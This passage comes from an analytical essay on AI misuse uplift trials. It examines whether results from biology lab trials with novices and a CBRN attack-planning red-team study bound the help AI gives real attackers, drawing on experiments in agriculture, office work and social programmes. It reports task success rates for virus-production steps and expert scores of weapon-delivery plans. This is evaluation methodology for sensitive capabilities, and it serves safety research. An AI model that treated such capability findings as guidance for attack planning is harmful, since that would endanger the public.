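The modern seed appeared to add 2.6 kilograms to the average harvest when farmers knew what they were planting, but only 0.5 kilograms when they didn't, and the smaller difference could easily have been due to chance. Farmers who knew they had traditional seed harvested the least and planted it on smaller plots than farmers who didn't know their variety, averaging 284 square metres compared with 349. Differences in plot size and other recorded inputs explained only a small part of the lower harvest, so Bulte and colleagues attribute most of it to effort they could not observe.

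They also worked out when the two experiments would bound what they call the true impact of the seed. Let D be the seed's direct effect, B the effect of extra effort that would have raised the harvest with either seed, and I the additional harvest from combining better seed with more effort. The true impact is D + I, because extra effort that pays off only with the new seed is part of what the seed makes possible. The open experiment measures D + B + I, and the double-blind experiment measures D + bI, where b is between 0 and 1 and indicates how much farmers adjust their effort when they are unsure which seed they have. If B and I are both positive, the open experiment gives an upper bound and the double-blind experiment a lower one. Uplift trials are open experiments, so if the same assumptions held for them, trial uplift would be an upper bound on the model's true impact on the participants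 themselves.

The evidence from Tanzania is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had no harvest measurement for 260 of the 583 households, mostly because farmers hadn't planted the seed. Özler criticised an earlier draft for leaving these households out, since a farmer's decision to plant may depend on what they know about the seed. When he counted them as harvesting nothing, the two traditional-seed groups had almost equal harvests, at 3.52 and 3.51 kilograms. The same calculation with the published figures gives 4.1 kilograms for farmers who knew they had traditional seed and 4.9 for those who didn't, which reduces the difference from 2.2 kilograms to 0.7. Özler also suspected that the purple powder led farmers in the double-blind experiment to believe they had modern seed, although 96 percent of them told the researchers they didn't know which type they had.

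Özler also objects that no government would hand out seed without telling farmers what it was, so the open experiment measures what a policymaker would want to know. The same applies to uplift trials, because attackers with a chatbot know they have one, and any extra effort this knowledge inspires is a real part of attacker uplift. But the uplift measured in a trial may also come partly from discouragement among volunteers in the comparison group, which attackers without a chatbot wouldn't feel.

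In the invented case where AI only makes people faster, suppose the comparison group gets discouraged and stops after 100 hours, while the AI group works all 156. Unaided success falls to 22.1 percent, and the trial uplift rises from 21.9 to 32.0 points. But an attacker who works equally long with and without AI can gain at most 25 points in this case, so the trial uplift is not a lower bound for any such attacker, including those who work only a little longer than the participants.

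### Evidence that chatbots replace effort

People with AI may also stop early, which has the opposite effect on trial uplift. The best-known evidence comes from office work. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 professionals, including marketers, consultants and grant writers, two writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes each. After the first task, half got access to ChatGPT. They spent an average of 17 minutes on the second task, 37 percent less than the 27 minutes the others spent. Graders who didn't know which group had written each text scored the ChatGPT group's texts 0.45 standard deviations higher.

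Noy and Zhang concluded in this working paper that ChatGPT "mostly substitutes for worker effort." Of the participants with access, 68 percent reported submitting its first answer unedited. As a group, participants with access stayed active for an average of only 3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and those who stayed active longer did not get higher grades. Their work also scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT answers that Noy and Zhang submitted to the same graders, so the researchers found no sign that human editing improved the result.

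With AI, people who had scored low on the first task got better grades and finished sooner, while those who had scored high got about the same grades and only saved time. If attackers followed a similar pattern, AI would mostly save time for those who could already succeed, rather than make them more likely to succeed. The experiment does not show that the high scorers had worked harder, though, because their earlier grades could reflect skill.

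The experiment also varied participants' incentive to make an effort. Some received a dollar for each point on a seven-point grading scale, while others could earn an additional three dollars for a grade of 6 or 7. The effects of ChatGPT were almost identical under both payment schemes, and the larger bonus didn't lead people to improve ChatGPT's answers. These results don't support the idea that AI helps more when people are more motivated, but a few dollars for a short writing task is a weak test of how a committed attacker would behave.

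In the other part, a fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so the groups could not differ in time. Grades were still 0.39 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT, but a difference that large could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). If the gain was real, ChatGPT let people produce better work in the same time. Both a faster writer with a short deadline and a more able writer would do that, so the result doesn't settle which of the two invented cases fits better.

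Suppose the AI group in the invented 156-hour trial worked 37 percent fewer hours, as these writers did, or about 98 hours. If AI only made people faster, 38.7 percent of the AI group would finish instead of 54.2 percent, and the trial uplift would be 6.4 points. Attackers who worked equally long with or without AI would gain at least that much if they worked between 156 and about 1,070 hours. Because early stopping makes the trial's result too small, the lower bound holds in more cases. But attackers might stop early too, which would also reduce their uplift.

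Noy and Zhang's published version (*Science*, July 2023) reports similar results from 453 professionals: time fell by 40 percent and quality rose by 18 percent. Later research supports the conclusion about effort for simple tasks, but not for all tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tends to help inexperienced and weaker workers most on simple tasks. The reviewers warn that some of this gain may come from "passive pasting", or submitting AI answers unchanged. On complex tasks, experimental results conflict about who benefits.

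The review counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goals are, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context matters. More than 70 percent of the experiments in the review used simple tasks. Many months of laboratory work would probably count as complex, so experiments on writing press releases and short reports are weak evidence of whether AI replaces effort there. A written exam-style question in an uplift trial is closer to the tasks Noy and Zhang studied.

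AI does not always reduce the time people spend on a task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students allowed to use AI and students without it both spent about 32 minutes learning. The estimated difference was 0.2 minutes, and the margin of error makes a reduction of more than about a minute and a half unlikely. However, students can't finish learning by pasting in an answer, as they could if the task were to produce a document.

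Relying on AI may also affect how much effort people put into the parts of a project where AI can't help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying from the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

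A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. After the chatbot was removed, the group that had used it still solved significantly fewer problems than the comparison group (71 against 77 percent), though the gap was smaller than in the first experiment. The chatbot group also skipped more problems (10 against 7 percent), but that difference could have been chance. People who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers did skip significantly more than the comparison group, but they had chosen to use it that way and may already have been less persistent. While the chatbot was available, people who had it skipped fewer problems than the comparison group. Liu and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to expect an attacker to try harder while a chatbot is useful and less hard once it stops being useful, but ten minutes of arithmetic can't show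 how large either effect would be over a year.

### Attackers' time is limited too

AI adds little after thousands of hours, but no attacker has unlimited time, and for some attackers that limit is a good defense of the lower bound. A person who works ten hours a week in secret needs about 45 weeks to reach 452 hours and nearly four years to reach 2,000. If AI only makes people faster, that person's uplift is at least as large as the trial's from about week 16 to week 45.

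Other attackers would pass the limit much sooner. Five people working full-time would put in 452 hours in less than three weeks, if they can divide the task efficiently. The reply also fits poorly with the premise that attackers have more time than participants. An attacker with only 50 hours to spare would gain 10.4 points in the same case, less than half the trial uplift. Using the lower bound here requires assuming that attackers have more time than participants but not too much more, and knowing only that they have more time isn't enough to justify that assumption.

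The limit could also be a deadline instead of a total number of hours. An attacker who wants to act before a particular event may have only a few weeks, so speed matters a lot. A trial with a similar time limit would be informative about that attacker even if AI only saved time.

### Time saved is itself uplift

If AI helps an attacker succeed months earlier than they otherwise would have, a success rate doesn't capture that gain, but trials can report it as time saved. In the case where AI only makes people faster, an attacker who wants a 50 percent chance of finishing has to plan for 277 hours without AI and 139 with it. For a 90 percent chance, the figures are 921 and 461 hours. AI halves the time in both cases, so it saves more hours for an attacker who wants to be more certain of finishing.

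On this measure, the lower bound can hold even when it fails for success rates. AI doubles the speed of both participants and attackers, so the trial's result applies to both. An attacker with 2,000 hours gains less than one percentage point in probability of success but finishes the task 200 hours sooner on average. A lower-bound claim therefore needs to specify whether uplift is measured in hours or in probability of success, and whether it is expressed in points or as a ratio. Some uplift trials, including the laboratory trial with 153 novices, record when people finish as well as whether they do.

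Attackers may not get the same speed-up that a trial measures, though. Noy told MIT News that ChatGPT saves less time in real work than in the experiment, because people have to write prompts and check facts. An attacker whose project would fail because of a single wrong answer has a strong reason to check carefully, which may take a long time without expert help.

Saved time matters most if attackers use it to make more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates "efficacy uplift", an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks that attackers can launch. It estimates risk by combining the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. The paper estimates that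 AI systems available at the time had increased the total risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios, and that none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

These figures are estimates by experts and by language models that simulated experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attempts than about probabilities. Separating the two kinds of uplift is still useful. If an attacker in the time-saving case starts again after each success, AI raises the average number of successes in 2,000 hours from five to ten but barely changes the chance of at least one.

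That is a serious increase for a criminal who sends fraudulent emails or breaks into companies for ransom, since each success brings in more money. It matters less for a group that needs only one successful attack. The group might use the time it saves to repeat failed steps or try something more ambitious, or it might finish early. Finishing early leaves the authorities less time to discover the project, a benefit that neither calculation includes.

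People do not always turn saved time into more output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which workers estimated how AI had changed their working time and their output. Those who saved more time did not tend to report producing more (the correlation was 0.008), and 36 percent of users reported a fall in output. These are workers' own estimates, and many employees have little reason to produce more when they finish early, while an attacker who is paid for each success has a clear reason to. Even so, the survey shows that it would be a mistake to count every saved hour as another attempt.

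### Some tasks take more than effort

Another reply is that some tasks are beyond most attackers however long they try. Two thousand hours of reading may not teach a person to recognise why an experiment keeps failing, and someone who has misunderstood a basic idea may keep building on the mistake. If AI supplies what these people lack, it raises the share who can ever finish, and the lower bound still holds, as in the invented case where that share rose from 10 to 30 percent.

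The reply holds only if AI supplies what is missing. Suppose that only 10 percent of people can ever complete the task, with or without AI, and that AI doubles their speed. Neither effort nor AI then helps the other 90 percent. The uplift averaged over everyone is a tenth of what it was in the original time-saving case. It is 2.2 points at 156 hours, peaks at 2.5 points, and is less than 0.1 points at 2,000 hours. The lower bound fails beyond 452 hours, as before. Defending the bound by pointing to a task's difficulty therefore requires evidence that AI gets people past the obstacle that stops them, as well as evidence that hard work does not.

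## Using results over time to tell saved effort from added ability

A trial that records when people finish can help show whether AI is saving effort or adding ability. A completion curve plots the share of a group that has finished by each hour. At any hour, the vertical distance between the AI and comparison groups' curves is the trial uplift so far. The horizontal distance is how much longer the comparison group takes to reach the same share.

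The gap between the groups with and without AI eventually closes if AI only saves effort, and persists or keeps widening if it adds ability, as the two invented cases in the previous section showed. But both groups start at zero, so the gap widens at first in either case, and only a long enough trial can tell saved effort from added ability.

### Why a trial that stops early can't separate the two

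In the hard task from that section, everyone finishes eventually, after an average of 4,000 hours without AI or 2,000 with it. In a second case, only half of people could ever finish without AI, everyone could with it, and those who can finish take 2,000 hours on average either way. AI's only effect in this second case is to make more people able to finish. The AI group's curve is the same in both cases.

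| Hours of work | Assisted success, both cases | Unaided success, faster | Unaided success, more able | Uplift in points, faster | Uplift in points, more able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 39.3% | 22.1% | 19.7% | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| 4,000 | 86.5% | 63.2% | 43.2% | 23.3 | 43.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 49.7% | 7.5 | 49.7 |

No trial of a realistic size could tell the cases apart at 156 hours. Early on, a group in which only half the people can finish, but at full speed, gains finishers at the same rate as a group in which everyone can finish at half speed. The rates differ only once the first group starts to run out of people who can finish.

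How long a trial needs to be therefore depends on how much of the comparison group has finished. If AI doubles people's speed, the gap is widest when half of the comparison group has finished. With a threefold speed-up, the gap is widest at 42 percent, and with a very small one, at about 63 percent. Until roughly half of the comparison group has finished, a widening gap is not evidence that AI adds ability.

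If the comparison group's curve then levels off well below the AI group's while people are still trying, AI has probably helped some people do what they couldn't have done without it. But a curve also levels off when people give up or turn to another task.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of this method, the laboratory trial with 153 novices. From June to August 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The comparison group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

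The researchers set a goal for each of five tasks but gave no instructions for reaching it. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and an RNA measurement.

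The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the comparison group (6.6 percent) succeeded. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The groups also differed little in timing.

Too few people finished the full sequence for its completion curves to show whether AI saves effort or adds ability. If the comparison group had kept finishing at the same rate, half of it would have finished after about 1,590 hours, which is ten times the length of the trial, or a year and a half at the trial's pace of 20 hours a week. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, partly attributes the low success rates to the "compressed timeframe" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

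More people succeeded at the individual tasks.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

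### Two tasks with enough finishers

Pipetting, the only task that most of the comparison group finished early, looks like a case of saved effort. Half of the AI group succeeded within about two days, and half of the comparison group within about three. That difference was significant, but by the end of the trial the groups' success rates were only 4.2 points apart.

The published averages also suggest that the gap narrowed. Hong and colleagues calculated the average time people took to succeed, counting anyone who hadn't succeeded by day 53 as taking 53 days. The AI group's average was 3.25 days shorter. Dividing that by 53 gives the average gap between the groups' success rates over the trial, 6.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 4.2-point gap at the end. This check is rough because the time analysis and the final success rates treat dropouts differently. The 3.25-day difference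 could also easily be due to chance.

For cell culture, the AI group's average was about six days shorter, a significant difference. This figure mixes speed with ability, because someone who succeeded on day 31 with AI and would never have succeeded without it counts as saving 22 days.

The cell-culture curves did not meet during the 53-day trial, and the gap between them averaged 11.3 percentage points. If nobody finished in the first ten days, the gap averaged about 14 points over the remaining days, close to the final gap of 13.6. The gap therefore seems to have opened well before the end and stayed open. But the comparison group's curve was still rising, with half the group successful by day 45 and 55.3 percent by the end.

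A pure speed-up could explain these results. If AI made people 1.45 times as fast and did nothing else, 68.8 percent of the AI group would succeed by the time 55.3 percent of the comparison group had. The median times, 45 days without AI and 31 with it, have the same ratio. With a speed-up of that size, the gap between the groups is widest when 56 percent of the comparison group has finished. So if AI only saved time, the trial ended almost exactly when the gap would have begun to narrow.

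Added ability could explain the final success rates just as well. Suppose that 65 percent of people could ever succeed without AI and 81 percent with it, and that those who can succeed take 82 hours on average in both groups. The table shows the success rates projected beyond the end of the trial under each explanation.

| Hours of work | Without AI, faster | With AI, faster | Gap in points, faster | Without AI, more able | With AI, more able | Gap in points, more able |
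|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | 55.3% | 68.9% | 13.6 |
| 312 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 10.3 | 63.5% | 79.2% | 15.6 |
| 624 | 96.0% | 99.1% | 3.1 | 65.0% | 81.0% | 16.0 |

These are only illustrations. Eight more weeks would have begun to tell the explanations apart, but distinguishing a 10-point gap from a 16-point gap would take far more than 153 people.

The comparison group did better at cell culture than the researchers expected. People usually learn skills such as sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of these novices succeeded without a mentor or a chatbot. An attacker who spent longer would probably do even better. If attackers succeed at cell culture more than 68.8 percent of the time unaided, the one-assumption bound gives no guaranteed uplift on this task.

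The AI group's lead in cell culture was wider among the 128 participants who met the trial's attendance standard than among all participants, but this isn't evidence that AI helps persistent people more. Among those 128, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the comparison group succeeded, a statistically significant gap of 17.2 points. Only 4 of the 25 people left out had succeeded, two in each group. Removing people who mostly failed raises both success rates and widens the gap between them, even if AI helps persistent people no more than others.

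### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, though Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its summary. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

People who reach later steps of a task may be more likely to finish it eventually. If so, a longer trial might have turned the AI group's lead into more completed tasks. But the comparison group could have used the extra weeks to catch up. A lead partway through a task, like a gap early in a trial, could therefore come from either saved effort or added ability.

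The molecular cloning results provide some evidence that AI did not get people past the main obstacle. The AI group requested materials sooner than the comparison group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. In the AI group, 28.6 percent reached an intermediate milestone, compared with 23.7 percent of the comparison group, but the AI group was slightly behind at the final step. The numbers are too small to show that AI hurt performance, but they are consistent with AI helping people start sooner without helping them past the point where the comparison group also got stuck.

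For cell culture, 75.3 percent of the AI group and 64.5 percent of the comparison group reached the milestone, and most of the gap had appeared by then. A large majority of those who reached it in both groups went on to finish, so AI seems to have helped mainly with achieving a first success. A persistent attacker might get past the same early difficulty by trying again. The researchers allowed unlimited attempts, and participants who succeeded typically needed four in the comparison group and three in the AI group.

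### What else could have moved the curves

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the curves for single tasks are hard to interpret because participants could work on several tasks in parallel, some tasks required success at an earlier one, and the researchers released tasks at different times.

Participants worked on tasks in parallel, so 100 hours in the laboratory may include many hours spent on tasks other than cell culture. The AI group may have succeeded at cell culture sooner because it spent less time on something else. The researchers therefore treat completion times as a measure of efficiency across the whole workflow, not of speed on one task. A curve that levels off is also ambiguous, because participants may have turned to other work.

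Because some tasks were prerequisites for others, an advantage on one carried over to the next. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the comparison group did. Of these, 14 in the AI group and 9 in the comparison group succeeded at virus production. If those who got to attempt it in the AI group had succeeded at the comparison group's rate, the AI group would still have finished 2.9 percentage points ahead. Nearly half of the 6.3-point difference in virus production could therefore come just from more people in the AI group getting to attempt it.

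Because tasks were released in stages, some curves cover much less time. Participants couldn't start the RNA task until session 23, which left at most 68 hours for it. A small gap on that task may mean only that the trial ended too soon.

The AI group also got new models during the trial, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. If a gap widened late in the trial, a better model might explain it instead of the extra hours. Keeping the same models throughout would remove this problem, but the results would go out of date sooner.

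### Revising a plan that already exists

Another way to test whether AI adds anything to a person's own effort is to let people do the work first and give them AI afterwards. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights did this with 527 "red teams" in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Each team was a single participant with limited scientific training who played an attacker and wrote a plan for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Nobody carried out the plans.

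| Group | Day 1, six hours | Day 2, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan without AI | Revise the same plan with AI |
| Control only | Plan without AI | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Plan with AI | Did not take part |

The researchers measured two kinds of uplift. "Generative uplift" is the gain from having AI while making a plan, which they measured by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who planned without AI on Day 1. "Revisionist uplift" is the gain from using AI to improve an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's Day 2 plans with its own Day 1 plans. Technical experts and specialists in terrorist operations scored the plans without knowing whether AI had helped.

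Revisionist uplift is closer to what an attacker who has already done the work would gain. A model that only produces a first draft quickly would add little for someone who has spent months on their own. Participants in the crossover group had already put in initial work of their own, so the model had to improve on what they could produce alone. The match is rough, because a persistent attacker would plan for far longer than six hours, and participants might have gained much of what the model added on Day 2 from another week of reading.

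The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the same score rose significantly in both comparisons, by at least a tenth of its scale. The radiological plans met this standard, and the researchers emphasise a generative gain in the plans' technical quality. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The chemical plans improved on operational scores when participants revised them with AI, but not enough to meet the standard, and they showed no technical uplift. After the researchers changed the model's training and content filters for the radiological domain, they retested it and it no longer exceeded their thresholds.

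The quality of the model's instruction did not predict these results. Experts rated it at least as good as an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical cases and 68 percent of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good instruction adds little to a plan if people can find the same information elsewhere.

### The group that should have come back

The estimate of revisionist uplift has a serious flaw. The crossover group had AI and four more hours on Day 2, and no group spent a second day revising without AI. A better plan on Day 2 could come from the model, the extra time, or looking at the plan again after a break.

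Suppose the crossover group's average score rose from 40 to 50. If the control-only group had come back for four hours without AI and improved from 40 to 47, the model would account for only 3 of the 10 points. In general, the model's contribution is the crossover group's improvement minus that of a group that revises without AI. If extra time helps at all, the published comparison overstates what AI adds to revision.

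The comparison of Day 1 plans doesn't have this problem, because everyone had six hours. Requiring uplift to appear in both comparisons therefore gives some protection against mistaking extra time for help from AI. The chemical result lacks that protection because its operational gain appeared only on revision, as we would expect if people simply used the second day to think harder.

Average scores for the plans made with AI show why the missing group matters. Experts scored each plan by estimating its chance of delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the nuclear material.

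| Domain | Technical experts, AI from the start | Technical experts, revised with AI | Operational experts, AI from the start | Operational experts, revised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

These figures don't measure uplift, because both kinds of plan involved AI. Operational experts gave the revised plans higher scores in three of the four domains, which might be explained by the extra time, since the people who revised had ten hours in total instead of six. Technical experts gave similar scores to both kinds of plan, except in the radiological domain, where they rated the revised plans much lower. Perhaps participants who had already committed to a plan were reluctant to abandon its weak parts. If attackers behave the same way, those who have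 already done a lot of work could gain less from AI than those who use it from the start.

The researchers told the technical experts scoring the plans not to mark one down for brevity if its author could probably have added the detail with more time, because a real attacker might have weeks or months. This makes the scores more relevant to persistent attackers, but the experts had to guess what more effort would have achieved. A second day without AI could have measured that.

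### What a small study can find

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a standard, harmless procedure that takes three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, one of the five people in the comparison group and three of the five in the AI group completed all three days. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were three and four. The gap halved from 40 percentage points to 20, as one would expect if AI mostly saved people a failed attempt. But a 20-point gap is a difference of one person. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the comparison group may have caught up because of that help rather than its own persistence.

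The Los Alamos researchers argue that studies like theirs should focus on mechanisms, meaning how AI changes what people do, rather than on statistical significance. They don't claim to have measured uplift precisely. They recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, as well as whether people succeed. In their study, five of the six first-attempt failures happened on the second day, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. A researcher who wants to know whether AI gets people past an obstacle would therefore look most closely at the second day.

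This approach can help where completion curves can't, such as in a trial that ends too early for the curves to close. If a model gives participants information that the comparison group finds an hour later with a search engine, it has probably saved effort. If it correctly explains a failure that nobody in the comparison group ever works out, it may have added ability. Observers can also see AI making tasks harder or slower. In preparatory work with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down.

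Watching ten people can't show how common a mechanism is, though, or whether it changes the final success rate. Observing so few people is most useful for explaining the results of a larger trial or choosing what a larger trial should measure.

The researchers also advise dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which would avoid the problem that prerequisites caused in the larger laboratory trial. Some of their other advice would make it harder to distinguish saved effort from added ability. They prefer tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, and suggest time limits as one way to create them. A time limit makes uplift easier to detect, but it also stops the trial while the gap between the groups is still growing, so nobody can tell whether another month would have closed it.

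### Newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with models released that year. In its comparison of earlier studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists only one controlled laboratory trial besides the two described here. That trial, an eight-person study by Anthropic in 2025, found no evidence of uplift. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users improve.

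A larger effect in a repeat would not by itself show that AI adds ability. METR's (2026) post on the laboratory trial gives 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. The cell-culture gap in 2025 was already 13.6 points, which is consistent with a speed-up that would have almost disappeared after 600 hours. Hong and colleagues suggest running future trials longer to give participants enough time to finish. Both the AI group and the comparison group would need that time.

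## Checking what help the comparison group was denied

A comparison group may lack help as well as time. An attacker without the model might ask a friend who studied biology, post a question online or use a different chatbot, and researchers often forbid participants to do any of these. Such rules make it easier to see what the model contributed. But if they leave the comparison group worse off than an attacker without the model, unaided success in the trial will be lower than the attacker's, and trial uplift can be larger than attacker uplift.

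### What the laboratory trial did not allow

Hong and colleagues describe in detail what their 153 novices could use. Participants went online only during the four-hour sessions, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The "Internet only" comparison group had search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines now show ordinary users by default.

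The other rules applied to both groups, but they probably didn't hinder both groups equally. The last column of the table is inference, because the trial did not test the effect of any single rule.

| Rule | Who had to follow it | Who probably lost more |
|---|---|---|
| No language models | Comparison group | Comparison group, by design |
| Read forums, question sites and social media, but never post | Both | Comparison group |
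| No chat rooms, messaging or email | Both | Comparison group |
| No laboratory teaching from staff, except on safety | Both | Comparison group |
| No study of the tasks outside sessions | Both | Unclear |

A novice whose experiment keeps failing needs advice about that experiment, and then a chance to try the advice and ask again. Forum posts and videos don't provide this because they were made to answer other people's questions. A knowledgeable colleague can provide it, and so can a chatbot, up to a point. The rules barred all participants from consulting a colleague, but the AI group could still ask a chatbot.

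How much the ban on colleagues mattered depends on how well the models of 2025 could replace a colleague. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. From week two to week eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the comparison group became more convinced that models would have helped. For molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so the ban can't have inflated the AI group's results much there. For cell culture, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, and the AI group finished 13.6 points ahead. A colleague who could look at the cells might have narrowed that gap.

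The ban on home study is harder to judge. If AI mainly saves reading time, studying in the evenings would have helped the comparison group catch up, but the AI group would have used its chatbots at home too. A real attacker can study at any time, with or without AI.

In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group said they had occasionally used AI against the rules, in a quarter of sessions at most. Even if those four had gained as much from it as the AI group did, their use would have narrowed the cell-culture gap between the groups by less than one point. More people may have cheated than admitted it. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers let participants confess without penalty after a trial, then exclude the data of those who do.

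The AI group did no better on the trial's main outcome, and the rules make that null result a little more convincing, because the comparison group kept pace despite them. The rules are a problem mainly for anyone who wants to treat a positive gap between the groups as the minimum that AI would help real attackers.

### When an attacker has someone to ask

Suppose 10 percent of people complete a task alone and 30 percent complete it with the model. A trial that bars help from colleagues would then find an uplift of 20 points. Suppose also that 25 percent would complete it with a knowledgeable colleague and no model, and 35 percent with both. An attacker who has such a colleague gains only 10 points from the model. If four in ten attackers have one, the average uplift across attackers is 16 points, so the trial's 20 points is not a lower bound.

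In this example, AI substitutes for the colleague's skill, but it could also complement it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while trained scientists can judge a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones. A colleague who did this for a novice would make the model more useful. If 50 percent succeeded with both AI and a colleague, the attacker with a colleague would gain 25 points from AI, and the trial uplift would be a lower bound for everyone.

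To find out which is right, researchers would have to let some participants in each group consult an expert. Paskov and colleagues report that some uplift studies give the comparison group access to human experts, and others give it alternative software. RAND's planners worked in teams of three whether or not they had a model, so everyone had teammates to ask, though not necessarily ones who knew biology. Experts helped participants in the Los Alamos pilot, but it was too small to show whether AI substituted for that help or complemented it.

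The one-assumption bound already accounts for help from colleagues, because it subtracts what attackers would achieve without the model, using any other help they can get. For the attacker with a colleague, the bound is 30 − 25 = 5 points. It holds in both versions of the example, but anyone who uses it has to estimate how much of that other help attackers can get.

### Substitutes in social experiments

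Economists who evaluate social programmes have long faced the opposite problem, because comparison groups find help elsewhere. *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues, 2000) examined a randomised evaluation of classroom training, using data from a national study of programmes under the US Job Training Partnership Act. People who did not get a place could take similar courses elsewhere. People who did get one could leave for something better, and about 40 percent of the treatment group dropped out. Accounting for both makes the training look much better for young people than the simple comparison does.

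The distortion can be large. Suppose a training course raises the chance of finding a job by 20 percentage points. If 60 percent of the people offered a place attend, and 30 percent of the comparison group take an equally good course elsewhere, the share of people who get training differs by only 30 points between the groups. The experiment would therefore measure a gain of 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. That is a fair estimate of the effect of offering places, but it is less than a third of the effect of attending a course for someone who would otherwise have had no training.

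Heckman and colleagues conclude that if one programme does no better than close substitutes, that is not evidence against that type of service, although people often interpret experiments that way.

Head Start, a US government preschool programme for children from poor families, is another case. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reanalysed a randomised study of Head Start and found that roughly a third of participants would otherwise have gone to a competing preschool. They estimated that Head Start raised test scores about as much as those preschools did. If Head Start adds nothing for that third, the measured effect averages their zero with the gains of the children who would otherwise have stayed at home, so the gain for this second group is about one and a half times the measured effect.

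People in a comparison group may get similar benefits from something that doesn't resemble the programme being tested. In *Substitution Bias and External Validity*, Morduch, Ravi and Bauchet analysed a randomised trial of a programme in South India that gave very poor households what they needed to start a new livelihood. They found no statistically significant lasting effect on consumption, income or assets, because the new income replaced wages that the households would have earned anyway. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where the available wage work was less attractive. Similarly, the same AI model could help attackers a lot if they have no other source of help, and only a little if they do.

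In all three cases, people could get substitutes, which shrank the measured effect. Misuse trials forbid substitutes, so they measure a larger effect than the model would have for any attacker who would have used one. Such a trial can still be a good measure of how much the model helps someone who has only a search engine, but it is a mistake to apply its result to attackers who have more than that.

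### AI as such, or one more model

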